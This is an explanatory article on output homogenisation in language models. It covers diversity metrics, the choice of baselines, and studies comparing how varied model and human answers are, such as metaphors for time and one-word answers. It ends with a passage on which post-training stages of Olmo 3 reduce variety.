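# Output homogenisation in language models and in assistants that predict what users want

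## What is output homogenisation, and how is it measured?

Output homogenisation means that a set of outputs is less varied than a stated comparison set. The term is used mostly in research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It usually concerns open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Suppose a thousand people send a chatbot that prompt, and eight hundred get a metaphor that compares time to a river. Each of the eight hundred has a usable metaphor but can't tell from their own chat how many others got the same one.

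Output homogenisation can refer to three effects. Within-model repetition occurs when a chatbot gives nearly the same answer whenever anyone asks the same question. Between-model similarity occurs when chatbots from rival companies give similar answers, so a user gains little by switching. A loss of collective diversity occurs when many people use a chatbot's suggestions in their work, such as poems or wedding speeches, and the finished pieces resemble each other more than they would have without the chatbot, even after editing. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) draws the same distinctions in a survey of research on output variation. Evidence for one effect does not show whether the others are present. Two models might each repeat the same metaphor across conversations, for example, but use different metaphors from each other. Users who discard a chatbot's repeated metaphor can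 also keep their finished work varied, even if its drafts were all alike.

Similarity is no fault in itself, either. Dhingra's example is the capital of France, where any variation in the answer is an error.

### From probabilities to answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

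A setting called temperature changes the odds before each draw. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$, then at temperature $t$ the software samples from

$$p_t(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/t}}$$

which is the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives. At $t=1$ nothing changes. Suppose that after the words "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8, and "thief" and "weaver" 0.1 each. At $t=0.5$ the river rises to 0.97. At $t=2$ it falls to 0.59 and the other two get 0.21 each. As $t$ approaches zero the most probable token wins every draw; as $t$ grows without limit every token becomes equally likely, nonsense included. Lower temperatures tend to give better text and less variety, according to the work that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reviews. Not every user has the choice. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes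 requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The probabilities themselves come from training, which has two broad phases. A base model is a model trained only to continue text. Ask one for a metaphor and it may well continue with a second writing exercise, since that is how a page of writing exercises goes on. Post-training makes the base model an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, describe the usual order of events:

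- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on examples that pair an instruction with an answer.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train it on ranked answers, so that the preferred kind becomes more probable and the rejected kind less so.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, for example because a program can verify that a sum is right.

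Every stage moves probability towards some answers and away from others. Researchers can therefore find which stages reduced variety by comparing the model's answers before and after each one.

### Assistants that fill in what the user has not said

An anticipatory assistant predicts what a user wants and supplies or does it before the user has fully stated it. These systems vary in how much the user has said before they act. At one end is word completion, as when a phone keyboard offers "late" after "running". An email program goes further when it finishes the sentence or drafts an entire reply for the user to send or change. A chatbot that receives "something for my mother's birthday" and returns a rhyming poem about flowers has inferred most of the request. At the other end, an assistant acts unprompted, for example by finding the birthday in the user's calendar and ordering flowers.

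Tasks further up the scale require less deliberate expression, which means working out what one means or wants and stating it in one's own terms. For example, someone typing a reply to a message cancelling dinner has to decide whether they are relieved or annoyed. They can skip that decision by tapping the suggested reply "No problem!", though that may be exactly what they mean.

Anticipating what users want can contribute to homogenisation because the assistant has to fill gaps in their requests. Without further information, its best guess is what most people would have wanted in that position. Personalisation is an attempt to improve on that guess by conditioning the model's output on information about the particular user.

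### The main measures

To measure homogenisation, researchers start with a set of answers to one prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers for each prompt in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, and Fortier and colleagues drew 50. The next step depends on whether the researcher is interested in words or ideas.

For words, the simplest measure counts distinct sequences. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, and

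$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) reported a count of this kind for single words and word pairs in chatbot replies, divided by the number of tokens. The answers "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain five different words out of eight, so their distinct-1, the score for single words, is 0.63. The answers "Time is a river" and "Years flow past like water" score 1.0 because no word recurs, although they express the same idea. Long texts also tend to score lower because they have to reuse common words. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the count by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws of the same length.

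A model's outputs can become more varied in wording but more similar in meaning, so measuring only the words can be misleading. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open model, with a version post-trained to reason before it answers. The length-corrected measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of how far apart the stories were in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

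The measure of meaning in that comparison rests on embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the closeness of two such vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, around 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For $n$ answers with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the mean over all pairs is

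$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A high $\bar{c}$ means similar answers. Some researchers report $1-\bar{c}$ instead, the mean pairwise distance, and there a high figure means variety.

A different approach sorts the answers into ideas and counts them. A bare count is misleading if one idea dominates, so researchers borrow a correction from ecology, where the same problem arises with species. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that use idea $i$, the effective number of ideas is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

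$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of ideas is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy as the observed mix. If 80 of 100 metaphors for time use a river, 10 a thief and 10 a weaver, the entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.64$, and the effective number is $e^{0.64}\approx 1.9$. The set contains three ideas but is about as varied as one split evenly between two.

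Taking the exponential of entropy gives a measure that doubles when the number of equally common ideas doubles. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Jost compares a forest of eight equally common species with another of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, but the entropies are 3 and 4 bits, whereas the effective numbers are 8 and 16. Jost also places the formula in a family of measures that differ in the weight they give to rare species. At one end, every idea counts fully however rare it is, and the metaphors score 3. Another member, the reciprocal of the summed squared shares, gives more weight to common ideas, and the metaphors score 1.5. The exponential of entropy sits between them because it weights each idea exactly by its frequency.

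Researchers still have to decide what counts as one idea. The effective number rises if they count a tide and a river as different metaphors. Splitting every category into two equal halves exactly doubles Jost's effective number, so figures from different labelling schemes are not comparable. It is also unclear how to count an answer that offers five metaphors and invites the user to choose. Dhingra distinguishes variety within a single response from variety across responses, and notes that current models tend towards the former.

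The Vendi score avoids labels by computing an effective number from the similarities themselves. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table $K$ that holds the similarity of every answer to every other, with 1 for an answer compared with itself. They divide the table by $n$, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that summarise how many independent directions the answers spread over) and apply the same formula as before:

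$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. If two metaphors have a similarity of 1 when they share the same idea and 0 when they don't, the eigenvalues for the example are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the Vendi score is again 1.9.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt typically have a cosine of about 0.7, rather than zero, when the answers contain different ideas. The table below shows what the measures would give for four imaginary sets of 100 metaphors, assuming for simplicity that the cosine is 1 for pairs with the same idea and 0.7 for all other pairs.

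| 100 metaphors for time | Ideas present | Effective number of ideas | Mean pairwise cosine | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rivers | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 80 rivers, 10 thieves, 10 weavers | 3 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Three ideas in near-equal shares | 3 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 100 different ideas | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 7.2 |

Between the last two rows, the number of ideas increases more than thirtyfold, but the mean cosine changes by only 0.1. Friedman and Dieng criticise average similarity in general for losing sensitivity as variety increases. Average similarity also cannot distinguish 80 outputs about rivers and a few about thieves and weavers from 100 loosely reworded outputs about rivers, since both sets might average 0.90. The Vendi score does better, but a score of 7 computed from raw cosines does not mean there are seven ideas.

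Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). In the metaphor example, variety is the number of ideas (three), balance is the 80–10–10 split, and disparity is the distance in meaning between a river and a thief. The effective number of ideas does not account for disparity. The researchers built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changed one component at a time in five steps, and checked whether each measure ranked the five sets correctly.

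Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did poorly. Its average correlation with the correct order was about half what it had been on simulated data. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best, with a correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, though much of the literature on homogenisation relies on it. Their test covers single sentences rather than whole answers, and some results changed with the embedding model, so the ranking of measures may not hold for stories or essays.

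### Similar compared with what?

A mean cosine similarity of 0.8 is uninformative unless we know what it would have been without the effect under study. That second figure is the baseline, and much of the disagreement about homogenisation is about baselines.

The easiest baseline to collect is the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose paper critiques the best-known study of similarity across models, found a median cosine of about 0.11 for such pairs. Comparing a figure of 0.8 with this baseline can overstate how much the ideas overlap, because two answers to one prompt also share a topic, a language and usually a rough length, all of which raise the cosine. The table above uses a more demanding comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Their median cosine was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea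 and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Much of the rise from 0.11 to 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether most of it does, because all the answers came from models, and any style that models share on a given topic may already have raised the 0.70 and 0.72.

Most people worry that models are narrower than the human writing they might displace, and the natural baseline for testing this is human answers to the same prompts. For example, if many of a model's answers compare time to a river, the model could have lost variety, or it could accurately reproduce a human habit that Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus. Only a matched set of human answers would show which is true. Such sets have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but set it aside because they suspected that language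 models had written most of the submissions.

The human and model figures also have to measure the same thing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier design that compared one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between two different people. The human equivalent of two runs would be asking one person twice. Another study used different statistics to measure agreement among models and among people, so we can't tell from it which group agrees more.

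Outputs can also be compared with a model's training data. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopt the term "generative monoculture" for outputs that are narrower than the source data. More generally, they ask which distribution a model produces and which one it should match. Asked for a random number between 1 and 10, OpenAI's GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. The narrowing is severe if each number should appear 10% of the time, as the request implies. It would look milder compared with human answers, because people also favour 7. Training data are difficult to use as a standard because most companies do not publish theirs. Even with access, researchers must decide which passages in a huge corpus count as answers to the prompt.

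A base model can stand in for data that nobody outside the company can inspect. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives some support for this. It compares text from base models with what people wrote on Reddit and in two collections of chatbot conversations, using MAUVE, a score that falls when the model's text either misses part of the range of human writing or strays outside it. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

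The prompt can undo this advantage, though. Fortier and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from Meta, complete the line "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same line, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Adding or omitting those four words can therefore change whether post-training appears to cause the narrowing.

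Some of a base model's variety also comes from mistakes. On one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues attributed less than a tenth of the variety lost in post-training to reduced variety among correct programs, and the rest to the loss of incorrect ones.

Human answers are the right comparison for claims about culture, although they are expensive to collect. A base model is a suitable comparison for claims about what post-training does, provided that the study reports how it prompted the model and, ideally, tries more than one way. A comparison with answers to unrelated prompts shows little more than that the model's answers were on topic.

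### Individual originality and collective diversity

The choice of comparison also explains how average originality can rise while the variety of ideas falls. Suppose four people each write a metaphor for time. Working alone, they produce a river, a thief, a road and a candle. A judge who reads them one by one finds all four familiar and gives each 3 out of 10 for originality. With an assistant's help, three of them write that time is a tailor who takes in the afternoons, and the fourth writes that time is a locksmith. The judge has rarely seen either idea and gives each piece 7. Average originality has more than doubled, but the effective number of ideas has dropped from 4 to about 1.8.

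Both figures are right. The judge compares each piece with everything they have read before, while the effective number measures how much the four pieces differ from each other. An idea can be rare in earlier writing but common in this week's batch, so experiments on co-written stories need a score for the whole set as well as ratings of the individual stories.

Where each person contributes several pieces, Jost's mathematics separates the two levels exactly. Alpha diversity is the effective number of ideas within a typical person's work, gamma diversity is the effective number in everyone's work pooled together, and beta diversity links them:

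$$\alpha \times \beta = \gamma$$

Beta ranges from 1, when everyone uses the same ideas in the same proportions, to the number of people, when no two people share an idea. If ten writers each have two favourite metaphors, which they use equally often and share with nobody, alpha is 2, beta is 10 and gamma is 20. If an assistant then gives all ten the same five metaphors, and they use only those, equally often, alpha rises to 5, while beta falls to 1 and gamma to 5. The group's range of metaphors has shrunk by three quarters even though each writer's has more than doubled.

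The calculation has to use effective numbers throughout. Jost shows the problem with raw entropies using two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none shared. The entropy of the average community is 85% of the entropy of the pool, which wrongly suggests that the communities are very similar. The ratio of effective numbers is 50%, the lowest value possible for two communities of equal weight.

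The same division works for models instead of writers. A low alpha then indicates that individual models repeat themselves, and a beta close to 1 indicates that different models produce similar outputs. If a study reports only the pooled figure, readers cannot tell which of the two it found.

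## How similar are the answers that language models give?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known measurements of how similar models' answers are. They took 37,426 short English messages that users had sent to GPT-4 models from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted the messages by whether they had one good answer or several, which left 26,070 open-ended queries, including requests for jokes, mottos, birthday messages, tips for managing a team and songs that suit a rainy night. About 58% of the queries call for creative content, and 15% for ideas.

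The similarity measurements use 100 of these queries. Three people judged each one, and in 89 cases a majority agreed that it was open-ended. They agreed less about how many reasonable answers each query had. About 35% of the ratings were above 20 and 19% were below three, so some of the repetition occurs on queries with few reasonable answers. But answers were also similar on the more open queries. Average similarity was 0.80 on those where at least one person saw room for more than 20 answers, compared with 0.84 on the narrower ones.

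### Repetition within and between models

Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each query 50 times at temperature 1, with a common setting that removes the least probable tokens before each draw. For each model and query, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. Among the 25 models in their main analysis, this average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Over the full list of models the share is about 70%, largely because the list includes many small models that repeat themselves less. The average exceeded 0.8 on 92 of the 100 queries for Qwen Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on 20 for one of Alibaba's smallest models.

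Rewording a query makes the answers only slightly less similar. For 30 of the queries, the researchers had a model write four paraphrases each. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings of the same query. Two users who independently think of the same request will therefore tend to get similar answers even if they phrase it differently.

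The similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. GPT-4o's answers had an average similarity of 0.88 to each other, 0.81 to DeepSeek-V3's and 0.75 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Someone who switches from GPT-4o to either model therefore gains some variety, and gains more with Claude than with DeepSeek.

Some answers overlapped word for word. One query asked for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The query contained "iPhone" and "with bold" but not "Elevate your" or "eye-catching". When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes the match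 less surprising. Schaeffer and colleagues add that people also give identical answers when a prompt has an obvious one, such as when completing the phrase "as busy as a".

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a reader could tell the models apart. For each query, they pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models, found the 50 most alike and counted how many models had written them. If every model had a distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. The actual count averaged about eight. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is therefore closer to complete separation (one model) than to complete mixing (about 22). Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

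### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt?

A cosine of 0.8 seems high compared with the original study's only reference point, random pairs of answers to different queries, which all scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In September 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues tested the threshold against a harder comparison, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. As the previous section described, these pairs have a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and many of them also pass 0.8.

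The researchers obtained the original answers of 43 models to 50 of the queries and used two methods to find pairs of answers with different ideas. In one, Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, read 100 answers to each of 15 queries and assigned each answer a core idea. In the other, a clustering program grouped the embeddings of the answers to all 50 queries. The table compares the results with the figures that Jiang and colleagues reported for answers to the same query in general.

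| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Cosine above 0.7 | Cosine above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the clustering program | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |

Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 for similarity even when their ideas differ, as with a river and a thief. But pairs in the original study pass that threshold roughly two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared prompt can't explain all of the similarity. The 61% figure comes from a run with min-p. Researchers dispute how this sampling method affects variety, but the original study's figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.

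Cosine is also only a modest guide to whether two particular answers share an idea. On a typical prompt, a pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The usual cosine between answers with different ideas also varies between prompts, from 0.33 to 0.81 among the 15 that Claude labelled. A varied set of answers would therefore pass a threshold of 0.8 on some prompts, while on others it is hard to reach without repetition.

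### The metaphors for time

*Artificial Hivemind* opens with the example of the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a flat chart and saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver". To draw such a chart, a program has to compress each embedding into two numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original answers and found that this step keeps less than a fifth of the variation in them, so answers that are close together on the chart can be far apart in the full embeddings.

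They also counted the metaphors without using embeddings. Claude Fable 5 read 2,150 answers from the 43 original models and 750 new answers from 15 mostly more recent models, and recorded everything each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones, far more often than any other comparison. The weaver appeared in 3.3% and 13.6%, less often than the thief in both sets. The rest were rarer comparisons, such as candles, trains and glaciers, 144 in all for the original models, though 66 of those occur only in the answers of one model that responds with brainstorming lists.

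Many of the rarer metaphors in the new answers come from responses that offered the user several to choose from. All 132 of these responses came from five of the 15 models, which often answered this way. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% used the river. The effective number of ideas among them was 1.9, the same as in the previous section's invented set of 80 rivers, 10 thieves and 10 weavers. Jiang and colleagues were right that one idea dominates, but wrong about a second cluster.

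Time is an extreme case, however. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors for 12 topics, which they chose before collecting any answers, and most of the topics produced far less repetition than time did. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the sampled answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 24% for food and 23% for nature.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now state that random pairs are "not a matched baseline" and describe the clusters as regions of a two-dimensional projection. They also present changes to training as one of several remedies, whereas they had earlier called for solutions at the training level. They kept the 79% figure and the range of 0.71 to 0.82.

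The revision does not add human answers. As of September 2026, no matched set of human answers existed for these prompts, and Schaeffer and colleagues called collecting one the most valuable next experiment. Other studies have compared models with people, but on different questions.

### One-word answers

Counting exact word matches avoids the argument about embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for a one-word example of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also gave them the prompt "Pick a word". Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. The most common word made up at least 80% of the answers to 28 of the 96 prompts, and its median share across all prompts was 58%. Almost any word would be a valid answer to "Pick a word", but 46% of the answers were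 "serendipity".

The one-word limit does not seem to cause this. When Parikh removed it, oak still led 95% of the replies and rose led 85%. The main exceptions were names. The models' favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because van Gogh's name is more than one word.

Models also don't simply repeat the most common words. Of the 122 different answers to "Pick a word", "serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency in ordinary text. Parikh calculated that if models drew from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would make up 12% of responses on average; its actual share is 63%.

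When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. Mustard accounts for 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla for 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison. A user who rejects the first suggestion and tries another model is therefore likely to get a second suggestion that many other users have also been given.

To compare individual models, Parikh scored each answer by how surprising it would be to someone who had seen only the other models' answers:

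$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a)+1}{N+V}$$

Here $\text{count}(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of their answers and $V$ is the number of different answers in the category. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Oak scores roughly 0.1 bits, and a tree that makes up 1% of the answers scores between 6 and 7 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's score is the average over all its answers.

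The scores ranged from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Assistants from the major companies were generally near the bottom, while models that hobbyists had adapted to play characters were often near the top. A model can score high because its answers vary from one sample to the next, or because it consistently gives answers that differ from other models' answers. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, scored 3.04 at temperature 1 but 0.94 at temperature 0, so its most probable answers were conventional and its variety came from random sampling. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" to the cheese prompt eight times out of eight, where most models answer "cheddar", so its users still get the same answer as one another.

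### Comparisons with people

Parikh could compare the models with US undergraduates for 20 of the categories, using a survey that psychologists had carried out around 2004. The students had listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first one each student wrote. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, against 36% of the students'.

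| Answer | Share of students who gave it first | Share of model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit: orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation: doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country: United States | 66% | 0.2% |

The averages don't show that some answers common among people, such as orange and tomato, can be almost absent among models. Models may omit tomato because it is botanically a fruit, but that doesn't explain why they rarely name orange. In the last row, the models' answers varied more than the students'. Most students named the country they lived in, whereas the models named Japan, France, Canada and others.

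Each model gave up to eight answers and each student only one, which could distort the comparison. Parikh therefore also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The two groups still did different tasks. For example, one listed many trees while the other named one. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers than students at American universities, which would widen the gap.

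Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared longer answers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each answered by about three different people, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of chats written by volunteers. Each of 23 open models then answered every prompt 50 times. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between two answers by the same model, 0.750 between answers by two different models and 0.657 between answers by two people.

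The largest gap, between 0.857 and 0.657, comes from comparing one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model. The gap does not show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, because nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. The like-for-like comparison, 0.750 against 0.657, gives a gap less than half as large.

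Length could have produced some of the gap, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers cut all the answers to 500 characters and measured their overlap in four-character sequences, which requires no embeddings. The overlap was 0.27 between two answers by the same model and 0.13 between two answers by different people, almost the same as before the cut. They did not repeat this check for pairs of different models, so the comparison between 0.750 and 0.657 depends on a single embedding model.

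The figure for two people, who may or may not have had the same idea, is 0.657, which is lower than Schaeffer and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.72 for models. A style that models share would produce this gap, but the prompts, languages and lengths also differ, so the comparison can't show whether a shared style raised the models' figures.

One model's answers were more alike than several people's answers in all 13 languages, with a gap in cosine similarity that ranged from 0.08 in Basque to 0.27 in Russian. Basque was the only language in which two people's answers were more alike than two models' answers. This is partly because the smallest models wrote incoherent text in some languages, and such text has a low cosine similarity with any other text. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded cases in which a model often strayed from the requested language. The better a model translated into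 a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, relative to people's answers. This is a correlation, and the sample has ten European languages and none from South Asia or Africa. If it holds more widely, users of smaller languages can expect more repetition as models improve.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) also compared models' responses with people's, using creativity tests. According to Parikh's summary, it found that the models' responses were far more similar to each other than people's were. Jiang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that this happens even when individual responses score highly for creativity. The tailors and the locksmith in the previous section likewise had high individual scores but low variety.

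### Answers in a format for software

Programs that use language models often request answers in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so that software can find it. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) compares models' answers to such requests with the same models' answers in ordinary chat. Parikh took 31 of the one-word prompts and added only a request to reply in JSON. Nothing forced the models to comply.

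In this earlier and smaller panel, "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers to "Pick a word" in chat and 64% in JSON, while the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all prompts, the average surprise score fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The favourite answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so the JSON format mostly made existing favourites more common. The exceptions were categories with a weak favourite, such as insects, where butterfly replaced ant.

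Individual models sometimes gave completely different answers in chat and in JSON. When asked for a fruit 20 times in each format, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra always answered "mango" in chat and "apple" in JSON. Switching to JSON does not always make a model's answers more like those of other models. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but did so every time in JSON.

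Parikh then tested other formats to see whether structure itself was responsible. XML, which also labels data and which models often use to operate other software, had about the same effect as JSON. The data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the whole set of prompts, although both raised the share of "serendipity" answers. Putting the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied. These results suggest that models learn to give less varied answers in the formats developers train them to answer in, but the ordinary text they learned from could also have contributed.

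A company that tests a model in a chat window may therefore overestimate how varied the model's answers will be in a product. For example, an app that asks a model in JSON to name each new user's virtual pet may get fewer different names than its developers saw when they tried the same request by hand. The experiment covers only one-word answers, so the effect on longer text in such formats could be larger or smaller.

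### Comparisons with what models learned

Wu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "generative monoculture" and use the training data available for a given task as their baseline. A model could match those data and still give less varied answers than people do, if the data already over-represented some answers.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) use base models in place of the data. They gave models from eight open families 64 differently worded requests for a solution to climate change and collected 50 answers to each. GPT-5 mini extracted the keywords, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics with the help of a clustering program. They could then see which solutions became more or less prominent after post-training and how far variety fell. Average similarity can't show which solutions changed, because it would be the same whether a model stopped mentioning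 public transport or nuclear power.

Peter and colleagues argue that their baseline is conservative. A base model is a compressed version of its training data, which is itself a filtered sample of what people have written, so comparing against it should understate the loss of variety relative to human opinion. This argument holds only if the base model doesn't add false variety by producing irrelevant text. The keywords are meant to exclude such text, and in a sample the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5 mini had found 94% of the relevant keywords.

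### Newer and older models

Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, which companies have since replaced several times. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested are mostly newer and include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average within-model similarity was 0.805 across the 12 metaphor topics, in line with the original finding that it typically exceeds 0.8. The share of time metaphors that used a river was about ten percentage points lower among the newer models. This drop might reflect progress, or it might reflect the choice of models, since the older set contained only open models and the newer set only commercial ones.

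The one-word census covers more releases, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the trend depends on the company. OpenAI's models became more conventional, falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores for Google's Gemini models fell from 2.11 to 1.13, and those for xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen also declined. Anthropic's Claude scores fell to the lowest in the census with Opus 4.5. Some later Claude releases rose again, with Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, but Fable 5.1 scored only 1.30. DeepSeek's scores went up and down.

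Across the six companies, newer models were somewhat more conventional, but the trend became weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero when Parikh compared models of similar size. Later models don't give more similar answers as a general rule, and there is no sign of a general improvement either.

The other studies provide less evidence about model age. Davey and colleagues compared model families and sizes, and Peter and colleagues compared stages of training and sizes. When Parikh analysed the models in the JSON experiment individually, six became measurably more conventional. These included GPT-4 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so the effect is not limited to older models.

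Some of the conformity of recent models comes from the chain of reasoning that many of them now write out before they answer. Users can turn this reasoning off in 25 of the models in the census. These models scored an average of 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with the default settings.

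## Where in training does the narrowing arise?

To find which stage of training narrows a model's output, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save after each stage. The evidence comes from open models, most of them small, because the companies behind the major chatbots do not release their intermediate checkpoints.

### One model, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint for every stage of post-training. They gave 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the same 15 tasks, which included summarising news, solving maths problems, writing programs, telling stories and discussing contested questions. One of the 13 is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it by three routes:

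- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which acted as teachers.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their 2.2 million examples came from a broader mixture of sources, including several of OpenAI's models.
- The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and preference training, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

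The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage. The measure is the mean pairwise distance in meaning, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

After fine-tuning on the two teachers' answers, Think had 38% of the base model's variety. The developers started Instruct from this fine-tuned Think model, and training it on the broader mixture of examples raised variety to 62% of the base level.

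Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In their account, two related teachers cover a narrow range of answers, and the model learns to reproduce it. The comparison supports this explanation but can't establish it, because the two sets of examples also differ in subject matter and in whether they include reasoning. A stricter test would keep the prompts the same and change only the number of teachers.

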